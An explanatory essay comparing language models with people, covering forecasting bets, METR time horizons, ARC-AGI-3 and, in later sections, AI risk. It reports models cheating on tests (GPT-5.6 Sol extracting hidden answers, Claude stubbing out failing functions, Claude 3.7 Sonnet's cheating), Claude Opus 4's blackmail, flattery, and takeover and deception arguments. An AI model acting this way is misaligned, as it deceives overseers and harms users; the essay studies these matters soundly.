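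Suppose someone starts with a 40% belief in H, or odds of 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. Researchers then find that models make a well-known human reasoning mistake. The person had given this result a probability of 0.8 if H is true and 0.6 if H is false. The second number is high because copying human text could produce the mistake even if H is false. The odds rise to 0.67 × 0.8/0.6 = 0.89, which is a probability of 47%.

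All the numbers here are illustrative. The table applies the same rule to other kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Likelihoods if H is true and if it is false | Odds multiplied by | 40% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared mistake | 0.8 and 0.6 | 1.3 | 47% |
| The same mistake turns out to be absent | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.5 | 25% |
| One match that human text can't explain | 0.5 and 0.1 | 5 | 77% |
| Ten shared mistakes, all independent | 0.8 and 0.6 each | 18 | 92% |
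| Ten shared mistakes with three independent causes | 0.8 and 0.6 for each cause | 2.4 | 61% |
| Ten shared mistakes that all come from imitation | 0.8 and 0.6 in total | 1.3 | 47% |

A long list of human-like biases can therefore be much less persuasive than it looks. If the ten mistakes were independent, they would multiply the odds by about 18. If imitation explains them all, seeing one should lead us to expect the other nine, and the whole list multiplies the odds by little more than 1.3. The real biases probably fall between these two cases. Itzhak and colleagues found that models with the same pretrained base tend to have similar biases, which is a reason to suspect common causes.

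Anyone who counts matches as evidence also has to count mismatches. With these numbers, a mistake that people make and models don't halves the odds, and it takes between two and three independent matches to offset it. But not every mismatch counts against general intelligence. Models that repeat long lists of digits perfectly are unlike people, but good memory isn't an obstacle. Failing at long Stroop lists does count against it, because general intelligence requires keeping an instruction in mind.

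The 77% is the hardest figure to reach in practice. The best candidates are networks that never learned from human sentences, such as those of Salvatore and colleagues, which recalled random lists of words in partly human ways that human text can't explain. But the likelihood of 0.1 also requires that the match would be surprising if H were false, and it wouldn't be very surprising. A small network could favour the start of a list because of how it reads, even if no network could ever run a laboratory or write a good novel. A likelihood ratio of five is therefore too high for this experiment.

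### What resemblance adds once models can do the tasks

When GPT-2 came out, it could do few useful tasks, so anyone who expected its successors to do more had to rely on indirect evidence. Researchers can now test models directly on such tasks, and the best scores on standard tests are already close to the maximum.

This means the resemblance adds less evidence. A teacher who wonders whether a pupil will learn long division might be encouraged if the pupil makes the same mistakes as others who later succeeded. Once the pupil can do a page of long division, the teacher hardly needs that evidence.

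Bayes' rule gives the same result. If strong test scores have a probability of 0.9 when H is true and 0.3 when it is false, they raise the 40% belief in H to 67%. A shared mistake with likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.6 would then raise it to 73%. But those likelihoods date from before anyone knew whether models could do the tasks. Among models known to be capable, the mistake may be nearly as likely either way, say 0.8 and 0.75, which would raise the belief only to 68%.

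Test scores are also limited evidence of general intelligence, because developers can train most easily on tasks with checkable answers, and general intelligence covers many tasks without them. Comparing models with people can help identify what the models are missing. For example, GPT-3 made fewer hurried mistakes on trick questions when it wrote out the steps. When a model fails at a task that people also fail under time pressure, it is therefore sensible to try letting it write out the steps. A mistake that people don't make, such as decoding a cipher badly because the message is unusual, is more likely to need a change in how the model learns.

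Evidence of a shared process could also indicate how far a good score will carry over to new tasks. A model that adds by a general method will correctly answer sums that nobody has written down, while one that relies on stored answers will not, even if both score the same on familiar sums.

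## How have past predictions based on the resemblance turned out?

Forecasts that AI models would keep improving have mostly come true, though sometimes later than expected. Forecasts that depended on models working the way people do have been less accurate or are hard to score. Few forecasters made predictions specific enough to check, so the record is short.

### Marcus's prompts and a five-year-old

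In June 2022, Alexander retested prompts that Marcus had used to expose the weaknesses of OpenAI's earlier models. He reports in *My Bet* that he chose nine that GPT-2 had failed, and a newer version of GPT-3 got between five and seven of them right, depending on how strictly they are marked. The newer version also scored 4.5 out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. In one of these, someone accidentally adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and the original GPT-3 had continued with "You are now dead." Alexander predicted that larger models would go on fixing errors of this kind.

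Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that the newer model did better on the examples but had the same underlying weakness. His collaborator Ernest Davis pointed out that Alexander had retested only the prompts the old model got wrong. If two equally good models each get any prompt right half the time by luck, the second will get about half of the first one's failures right and look like a big improvement. When Davis ran the full set of questions from 2020, the newer model did only modestly better and got some questions wrong that the old one had got right.

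In 2023, GPT-4 answered all 15 prompts correctly. The prompts had been public for years, so the answers could have come from its training data, but it also answered a couple of reworded versions correctly. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from size.

Alexander also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. He argued that a five-year-old has the same parts of the brain as an adult and uses the same processes, but less well, so GPT-3's mistakes didn't prove that it lacked some special ability to model the world. This argument from resemblance rests on one child and on similar scores, which are the weakest kind of similarity. His forecast didn't depend on it, because larger models could make fewer mistakes whether or not they work like children. Alexander accepted that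 language models might work quite differently from people and still be powerful.

Marcus also made a forecast, offering to bet that within a day of getting access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures in its reasoning about objects, time and causes. Alexander declined because he expected the same. It was indeed easy to get GPT-4 to make mistakes, at least on tasks such as decoding improbable messages, but because both men had expected failures, we can't use the result to judge which of them was right.

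Alexander and Marcus disagreed more about what general intelligence will require. Alexander gave a 60% chance that it needs a paradigm shift and 34% that the shift will involve adding the symbol-handling methods that Marcus favours. Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, put these figures at 90% and 80% and accepted both as bets. The bets are still open, and their terms may be hard to apply. Marcus would count it as a shift if a language model became one component of a larger system that could store and read back symbolic statements. Alexander's forecast allowed for extras such as sensors and ways of acting on the world. Each side could cite a coding agent that keeps notes in files and runs programs as support for its view.

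### The bet on images

In 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could usually draw the things a prompt mentioned but often combined them wrongly. A prompt for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick might produce an astronaut wearing lipstick. Alexander expected such problems to disappear within months. A reader called Vitor replied that solving them would take a real internal model of the world, and the two bet $100 on it.

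*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reprints the terms of the bet. On 1 June 2025, the best image generator would get five prompts and ten attempts at each. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one attempt was correct in every detail. Gwern would settle any disagreement.

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 | Alexander |
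| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | OpenAI's DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern |

Alexander claimed victory after three months, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge AI had his staff check the images. The staff passed only the cat in a top hat. Forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance that a model would satisfy Chen in 2023 at 90%, but none did.

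Alexander therefore won the bet but was wrong about the timing. He had also predicted that a DALL-E 3 that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different" would solve all of these problems, but DALL-E 3 passed only two prompts. The bet's terms allowed any kind of model, so GPT-4o's success doesn't establish that greater size fixed the errors, although Surge AI presented the bet as a test of whether bigger models of much the same kind would do so.

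Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, accepts that Alexander won his bet but denies that AI has mastered this skill. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. Marcus adds that the bet's five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. However, he found that GPT-4o could draw a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, which was not one of the five prompts, so memorisation is unlikely to explain all the progress. He predicts that failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

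GPT-4o also failed a harder prompt that Alexander wrote, about a fox with a newspaper, a basketball and a raven. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, but admitted that he couldn't prove the comparison and that the model can access the prompt throughout. The evidence for the comparison is mixed, since language models repeat long lists of digits perfectly but fail long Stroop tests.

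### How much computation does general intelligence need?

In 2023, a supporter of the universal learning hypothesis predicted that general intelligence would take about as much training computation as GPT-4. The forecast accompanied an estimate that the brain performs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations in its first thirty years, which works out to roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second.

The forecast could mean that this much computation is enough for general intelligence, or that general intelligence needs at least this much. GPT-4 is the obvious test of the first reading, and it could not reliably count letters. Better methods might get more out of the same computation, but nobody has yet built an undisputed general intelligence with any amount. Only a general intelligence that used less computation could refute the second reading. The estimate for the brain also covers a hundredfold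 range, so it is a rough guide on either reading.

The same forecaster argued that models trained on human text would share many human biases and limitations. This prediction is easier to check, and the results are mixed. Newer models have kept some human biases, such as anchoring, but lost or reversed others.

### Do language models only make snap judgements?

The forecast with the clearest stated test comes from a 2023 online discussion. One participant argued that GPT models do what people do when they make quick, intuitive judgements, and often do it much better. The participant compared GPT-4's chess to that of a slightly drunk grandmaster playing a very fast game blindfolded, and said the claim would be wrong if GPT-5 could natively debug a complex new system by working out how its parts interact.

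The closest comparison in 2026 is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, and estimates that a small team would have needed a year. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, according to *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026).

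Sumner first spent three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude wrote the rules down in a guide. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote a translation, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the fixes. The first full draft didn't run. The compiler, which turns code into a working program, eventually listed about 16,000 errors, and the copies divided them up. They then worked through Bun's existing tests until the new version passed on all six platforms.

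Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, had not believed the technology could do this, but he concedes that Sumner succeeded. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) still asks why anyone should trust the tests to catch every mistake in a million lines that no person reviewed, when they had missed so many bugs in the Zig version. *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* mentions 19 known faults that the port introduced, which the developers say they have fixed. Both men have a stake in the dispute, Kelley as Zig's creator and Sumner as an employee of Anthropic, which owns Bun. The new version is nevertheless in use. Willison (2026) found signs in July that Anthropic's coding tool already ran on it, and Bun's developers released it to everyone in August with *Bun 1.4* (2026).

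Whether the port refutes the snap-judgement claim depends on what "natively" means. The participant treated GPT-4 with a tool for running Python as a different kind of thinker from GPT-4 alone, so work done with tools doesn't count as native. By that standard the port as a whole was not native, because Claude relied on the compiler and the tests. It also relied on Sumner, who spent most of the 11 days watching for problems and changing the instructions. At one point, when functions wouldn't compile, copies of Claude were replacing them with empty ones. Claude was also translating Bun's existing code rather than writing a new system.

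Written reasoning is harder to exclude. Because users often had to ask for it in 2023, another participant in the discussion saw it as the user's method rather than the model's. Reasoning models now write out their steps without being asked, so it seems fair to count those steps as the model's own, as we would count a person's silent reasoning.

On that reading, one episode from the port comes close to refuting the claim. A copy of Claude reviewed a change after seeing only the changed code. It worked out that Bun would pass memory to a library that needed it later, that Rust would free the memory too early, and that the library would then free it again. The code had compiled and looked plausible. Finding the bug seems to require following what different parts of a system do over time, although an experienced programmer might recognise this type of bug at a glance.

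The claim could still be true of each token, since a long chain of thought could consist of thousands of quick judgements. But nothing a model achieves could refute that version of the claim, because enough quick judgements in a row might accomplish anything.

### Which forecasts needed models to be like people?

| Forecast | Result by October 2026 | Did it need human-likeness? |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models will fix the errors in Marcus's prompts (Alexander, 2022) | True | No |
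| Image models will pass three of the five prompts by June 2025 (Alexander, 2022) | True | No |
| They will do so within months (Alexander, 2022) | False | No |
| GPT-4 will still make many simple errors (Marcus, 2022) | Broadly true | No |
| Failures with images will be easy to find at the end of 2027 (Marcus, 2025) | Open | No |
| General intelligence will take about as much computation as GPT-4 (2023) | False if it means "enough"; otherwise open | Partly |
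| Models will share many human biases (2023) | Mixed | Yes |
| Models natively make only snap judgements (2023) | Doubtful if written reasoning counts | Yes |

The forecasts that came true required only that models keep improving or keep making mistakes. Someone who thought language models were nothing like people could have made them all by looking at how quickly earlier models had improved, so their success is little evidence that models resemble people. Similarly, Vitor's lost bet counts against his view that models could not compose images, but it does not show how GPT-4o does so.

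There are also too few cases to rank the forecasters. Alexander got two of his three forecasts in the table right, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well half the time. His two correct forecasts are not independent, since both depended on AI models improving quickly after 2022. The cases are not a random sample, because people are more likely to remember and write about a forecast that somebody has publicly bet on.

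## Can the difficulty of a task for people forecast when models will do it?

To some extent it can. For software tasks with a clear right answer, the time people take is a fairly good guide to whether a model can do the task, and researchers have used this to project when models will be able to do longer tasks. It is a weaker guide for other kinds of work. Until the middle of 2026, the best models failed almost completely at some games that people find easy.

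### How METR turns human time into a forecast

The best-known forecasts of this kind come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model is usually several times faster than the person.

The measure relies on one similarity between models and people, which is that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. It doesn't require models to make the same mistakes as people or follow the same steps. Some independent evidence supports this similarity, since reasoning models tend to write more before answering problems that take people longer.

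Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks. In one of the shortest, which takes people three seconds, the model picks out a type of file by its name. In one of the longest, which takes eight hours, it makes a program for testing financial trades run much faster. Specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity attempted most of the tasks, and a typical successful time became the task's length. Each model then tried each task about eight times. To describe a model's results, Kwa and colleagues fit a curve:

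P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β were 0, the model would do equally well on short and long tasks, and human time would be no guide to its success.

The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every 207 days. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. To reach a month of work (167 hours), that horizon would have to double about 6.5 times, which at the same rate would take 3.7 years, until about the end of 2028. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was slightly later, in mid-2029, because o3 was above the long-run trend. Extrapolating the faster trend among models from 2024 and 2025 gave 2027.

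### A worked example

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. These two numbers determine the whole curve of success rate against task length, because the 80% horizon equals h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets the curve's steepness (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026).

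The calculation is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and an 80% chance has log-odds of ln 4, or 1.39. Going from 27 to 289 minutes takes log₂(289/27) = 3.42 doublings. Each doubling in length therefore lowers the log-odds by

1.39 / 3.42 ≈ 0.41.

An eight-hour task lasts 480 minutes, which is 0.73 doublings longer than 289 minutes. The log-odds of success are −0.73 × 0.41 = −0.30, so the predicted chance is 1/(1 + e^0.30), or about 43%. The same curve gives 91% for a five-minute task and 22% for a 40-hour one.

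This curve is unusually gentle. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were typically four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies that the log-odds of success drop by 0.54 to 0.69 per doubling of task length. For Opus 4.5 the 80% horizon was nearly eleven times shorter, so human time predicted its success less well than it did for earlier models. The curve also fits badly for the longest tasks. One online critic pointed out that Opus 4.5 had solved none of the tasks of 16 to 32 hours, where the curve predicts success on a quarter to a third. There were few tasks that long, so the failure could be bad luck. The figures also predate March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves.

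### What does human time leave unexplained?

When Kwa and colleagues averaged success over all their models, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in success between tasks. That is a strong relationship, but the tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours, a factor of more than 100,000. Height predicts reading ability well across a group that ranges from toddlers to adults, but it doesn't help to compare two adults. Similarly, human time may distinguish tasks that take seconds from tasks that take hours without predicting which of two 20-minute tasks a model is more likely to complete.

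Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

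Among tasks that take people a similar amount of time, models tend to either always succeed or always fail on a given task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A "50% chance" of success at that length therefore mostly means that GPT-5 could do about half of the tasks, and some feature other than length must determine which half.

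One such feature is what Kwa and colleagues call messiness. A messy task might give no clear feedback or require the model to look for information that nobody has pointed out. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. Messiness may therefore push back the forecast date without changing the trend.

How long a task takes people also depends on who does it. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. Models succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire who doesn't yet know the project.

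Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis object to measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into the tasks but calls this premise flawed. A task can take a long time because it requires an insight or because it involves a lot of typing, and only the insight is necessarily hard for a computer. METR avoids the most obvious cases by counting a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, but a single coherent task can still be long because it contains many easy steps.

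### Why are the latest horizons so uncertain?

The 50% horizon has grown from seconds to many hours in seven years. The figures below come from Kwa and colleagues, METR, and Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2024 | 40 minutes |
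| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks used for this table. To estimate a model's horizon, researchers need tasks that it can do and tasks that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence for an upper limit on its horizon, and METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The lengths of the longest tasks are also doubtful. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set of tasks, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the lengths of the rest.

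This uncertainty makes it hard to tell whether progress has sped up. Opus 4.6 came about ten months after o3. If the horizon had kept doubling every 207 days from o3's level, it would have reached about 5 hours by then. The central estimate for Opus 4.6 is far higher, at 12 hours, but 5 hours is at the edge of its confidence interval. The estimates for the two models also come from different versions of the task set.

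Cheating adds to the problem. METR (2026) began to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon in June but found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. This let it skip the work that made the task long for people, so counting it as a success would overstate the horizon.

Other sets of tasks also show time horizons growing rapidly, but the horizons differ in length. *WeirdML time horizons* finds a doubling time of 4.8 months on machine-learning problems, with horizons of 24 minutes for GPT-4 and about 38 hours for Opus 4.6. Timing people was too expensive, so language models estimated how long a human researcher would need. If those estimates are consistently too high, the horizons will be too long, but the doubling time could still be right.

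*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's next set of measurements. The new tasks include some that take people far longer than the old ones and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by *MIT Technology Review*. Models continued to improve exponentially on some of the new tasks. But METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new tests of AI useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are consistent with models' slow progress in matching people's commonsense judgements, which also have no simple answer key.

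### Do the horizons apply to real work?

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls many of them extremely unrealistic and says that METR measured human completion times on a small, biased sample of people. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that METR's chart covers only software and that a 50% success rate is a low standard. A model with a 16-hour horizon may still be unable to watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly.

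METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In some areas, the time a task takes people barely predicts whether models will succeed at it. As evidence, Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's results on understanding videos and a 2026 study of a broad range of economically useful tasks.

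OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's research tasks without help, which provides a check from real work. The table's first two rows give OpenAI's figures. The other rows are rough calculations from those figures, using the same method as for Opus 4.5 and the midpoint of each range of task lengths.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
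| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Fall in log-odds per doubling | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2¼ hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

Longer tasks were harder for the agents here too, and the slopes were similar to METR's. The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, but the 80% horizon hardly changed, because success improved most on the longest tasks and the curve became flatter. The 80% figures are the least certain, since they come from extending the curve to tasks well under two hours. Even so, they suggest that the same progress can look fast or slow depending on the success rate chosen. METR, by contrast, had found similar trends at 50% and 80%.

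The kind of task also mattered. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. In log-odds, that gap equals the effect of about five doublings in task length, although the two kinds of task may also have differed in length.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, argues from such data that horizon forecasts are badly misleading. Naam puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and nine minutes for Google's. Estimates that extend METR's results to the newest models are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of that gap probably comes from differences in whose working time is used to measure task length. If the companies estimate lengths for employees who know the project, and contractors would take 5 to 18 times as long, a 33-fold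 gap shrinks to between two- and seven-fold. The remaining gap would still move a forecast by one to three doublings.

### Games that people can solve and models could not

Human difficulty is least useful for forecasting model performance on tasks that people do easily without knowing how. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a test of small games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve every game, but the best model in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The same model had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks.

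Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Someone forecasting from human difficulty would have expected Opus 4.6 to do well, because the games are easy for people, and would have had no basis for predicting that models needed another six months.

Astra's 62.7% was with the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its input. Much of the remaining difficulty therefore seems to have come from keeping track of earlier events in the game rather than working out the rules.

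Such games show that exceptions exist but not how common they are. Kwa and colleagues warn that researchers often choose test questions because current models fail them, which biases comparisons with people. METR's set has the opposite bias, since it favours tasks that a program can score, which are the easiest to train models on.

### Defining general intelligence by human abilities

To forecast general intelligence, researchers have to decide what would count as reaching it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to correlate in people. These abilities include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory and vision, and each counts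 for 10% of the total score. Google DeepMind's cognitive framework likewise breaks general intelligence into separate abilities and compares models with people on each.

GPT-4 scored 27% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test and GPT-5 scored 57%. A straight line through those scores would reach 100% in early 2029, but only if the missing abilities are as easy to add as the earlier ones were. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, while both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. A future model could score 90% and still forget everything it was taught the day before, which would rule it out for most jobs. The separate scores are therefore more useful for forecasting than the total.

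Such tests may not measure the same thing in a machine as in a person. A reader raised this objection in a 2025 comment on an introductory article by AISafety.info. Playing chess at grandmaster level indicates high intelligence in a person, but computers have done it since the 1990s without being generally intelligent. The commenter thought that exam results mislead in the same way, and cited ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the ARC series on which models at the time scored well below the average person.

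The objection is strong because human tests rely on correlations between people's abilities. Someone who can repeat a long list of digits usually also controls their attention well, so a short memory test is evidence about abilities it doesn't measure. A psychologist who gave a language model only the digit test would wrongly conclude that it controls its attention well, because models with perfect scores on that test still fail long Stroop tests.

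METR's tasks are less open to this objection because they are samples of the work itself. A model that fixes a program has done the work, whatever ability it used. The objection does apply when someone uses the result to predict success at untested work, such as managing a project for a month.

Researchers can learn which abilities go together in models by testing many models on many tasks. Software tasks seem to share a common ability. Kwa and colleagues found that models tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. Nguyen and Fithian could describe the results fairly well with one ability score for each model and one difficulty score for each task.

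Rescaling those ability scores gave a result almost identical to METR's chart of time horizons. The chart may therefore be a good record of how fast models are improving at software, even where its conversion into human hours is unreliable. The ability scores are enough to forecast that models will keep improving at software, but forecasting that they will manage a month of work by a certain date also requires the conversion, and assumes that it holds for tasks longer than any METR has timed people on.

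## Does the resemblance make dangerous behaviour more or less likely?

Learning from human text probably makes a model less likely to develop aims that people would find incomprehensible, but more likely to pick up human faults such as flattery and deceit. Experiments show that a small amount of bad training can bring out a harmful, human-like character in today's models. Researchers disagree most about the aims that far more capable models would have, for which there is much less evidence.

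### Human aims or alien aims?

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI trained by anything like present methods will have preferences very different from ours. They expect such an AI, once it is more powerful than people, to kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Their main analogy is evolution. It would have been hard to predict that natural selection would produce animals that enjoy ice cream, and they think it is just as hard to predict an AI's preferences from what its developers trained it to do.

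An older argument for the same conclusion is that human minds are a tiny part of the range of possible minds, so a mind picked at random would almost certainly be unlike ours. Supporters of the distillation explanation, in which a model partly learns to think like the people who wrote its training text, reply that training doesn't pick at random. If the text pulls a network towards human ways of thinking, the number of other possible minds doesn't matter. This reply doesn't imply that AI is safe. One of its supporters thinks AI is dangerous because people are dangerous, and that if AI does end humanity, it will probably do so by slowly outcompeting people economically.

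In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject the comparison between training and evolution. They founded the AI company Mechanize and wrote the essay to answer critics of its work. They point out that evolution can only adjust the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns during life, whereas training adjusts every weight in a network. They therefore think training is more like a person's own learning, through which someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

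But an upbringing can also teach someone which opinions to express. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly consider a chatbot's friendliness poor evidence, because developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker's homemade cookies could also be poisoned, but nobody believes this without specific evidence. This comparison assumes part of what is in dispute. We trust the coworker because we have long experience of other people, and it is unclear how far that experience applies to a language model.

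The two sides also disagree about what past misbehaviour shows. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of behaviour as signs of alien drives, including Claude Opus 4's blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on coding tasks, ChatGPT's extreme flattery after an update, and antisemitic posts in which xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that all of these are distinctly human.

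Most of the list fits both theories. Any system rewarded for passing tests might learn to cheat, and one rewarded for users' approval might learn to flatter, even if it had never read human text. The Grok case is better evidence for Barnett and colleagues, since a system could hardly have referred to Hitler without learning from people. But the case doesn't help predict whether more capable systems will be safe, because it is evidence only about where the behaviour came from.

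Much depends on whether a network can learn to plan as people do without learning to value what they value. Some people think intelligence and values rely on largely separate mechanisms, so a model could acquire one without the other. Others reply that choosing a plan involves judging which outcomes and methods are acceptable, so a model that learns human planning will learn some of those judgements too. This is plausible, but the training text also includes plans made by fraudsters, so the judgements a model learns may include theirs.

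Even a system with entirely human aims could be dangerous. A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay objected that a single superintelligent person would also risk disaster, because their preferences would differ from everyone else's and probably be selfish.

### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a more detailed account of why models behave like people. They argue that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas. For example, to continue a story about a man who must recommend a former colleague for a job he secretly wants himself, the model has to represent what each of them wants and knows. Post-training then selects and refines one character, which they call the Assistant. A user who talks to Claude is mostly dealing with this character, much as someone reading a novel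 deals with its characters rather than its author.

The account predicts how training will generalise. Each training example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response. In its strictest form, it treats each example as evidence about the character and applies Bayes' rule.

Suppose the odds of the Assistant being malicious rather than well-meaning start at 1 to 10,000, and a malicious programmer is 50 times as likely as a well-meaning one to put a security hole in a customer's code without saying so. One example of such code raises the odds to 1 to 200, and three raise them to 12.5 to 1 in favour of malice. If the customer had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson, both kinds of programmer would be about equally likely to write it, and the odds would hardly change. These numbers are illustrative, and Marks and colleagues consider the strict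 version somewhat too strong.

Developers apply this idea in a technique called inoculation prompting, training a model on the same insecure code but with prompts that ask for it. The model then doesn't become malicious in general. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child acting and doesn't encourage bullying the way praise for real bullying would.

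Some of the evidence comes from behaviour that developers had no reason to train. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's answer with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories of AI takeover. So an aim that looks alien can come from human writing. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

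*Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers could detect emotional content in a model's internal vectors as accurately before post-training as after it. This fits the claim that post-training mostly reuses what the model already has.

The question that matters most for safety is whether the Assistant's character explains everything the system does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views:

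- The "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, is that the network has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant, as an actor plays a part.
- The "operating system" view is that the network has no goals and merely runs the simulation, so any goals belong to the character.
- The "router" view is that the network develops a simple mechanism for choosing between characters, and this mechanism may serve a goal that none of them has.

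They illustrate the router view with a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to simulate Alice lying or to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, the system deceives its users even though neither character lies, so searching the characters for dishonest traits would find nothing.

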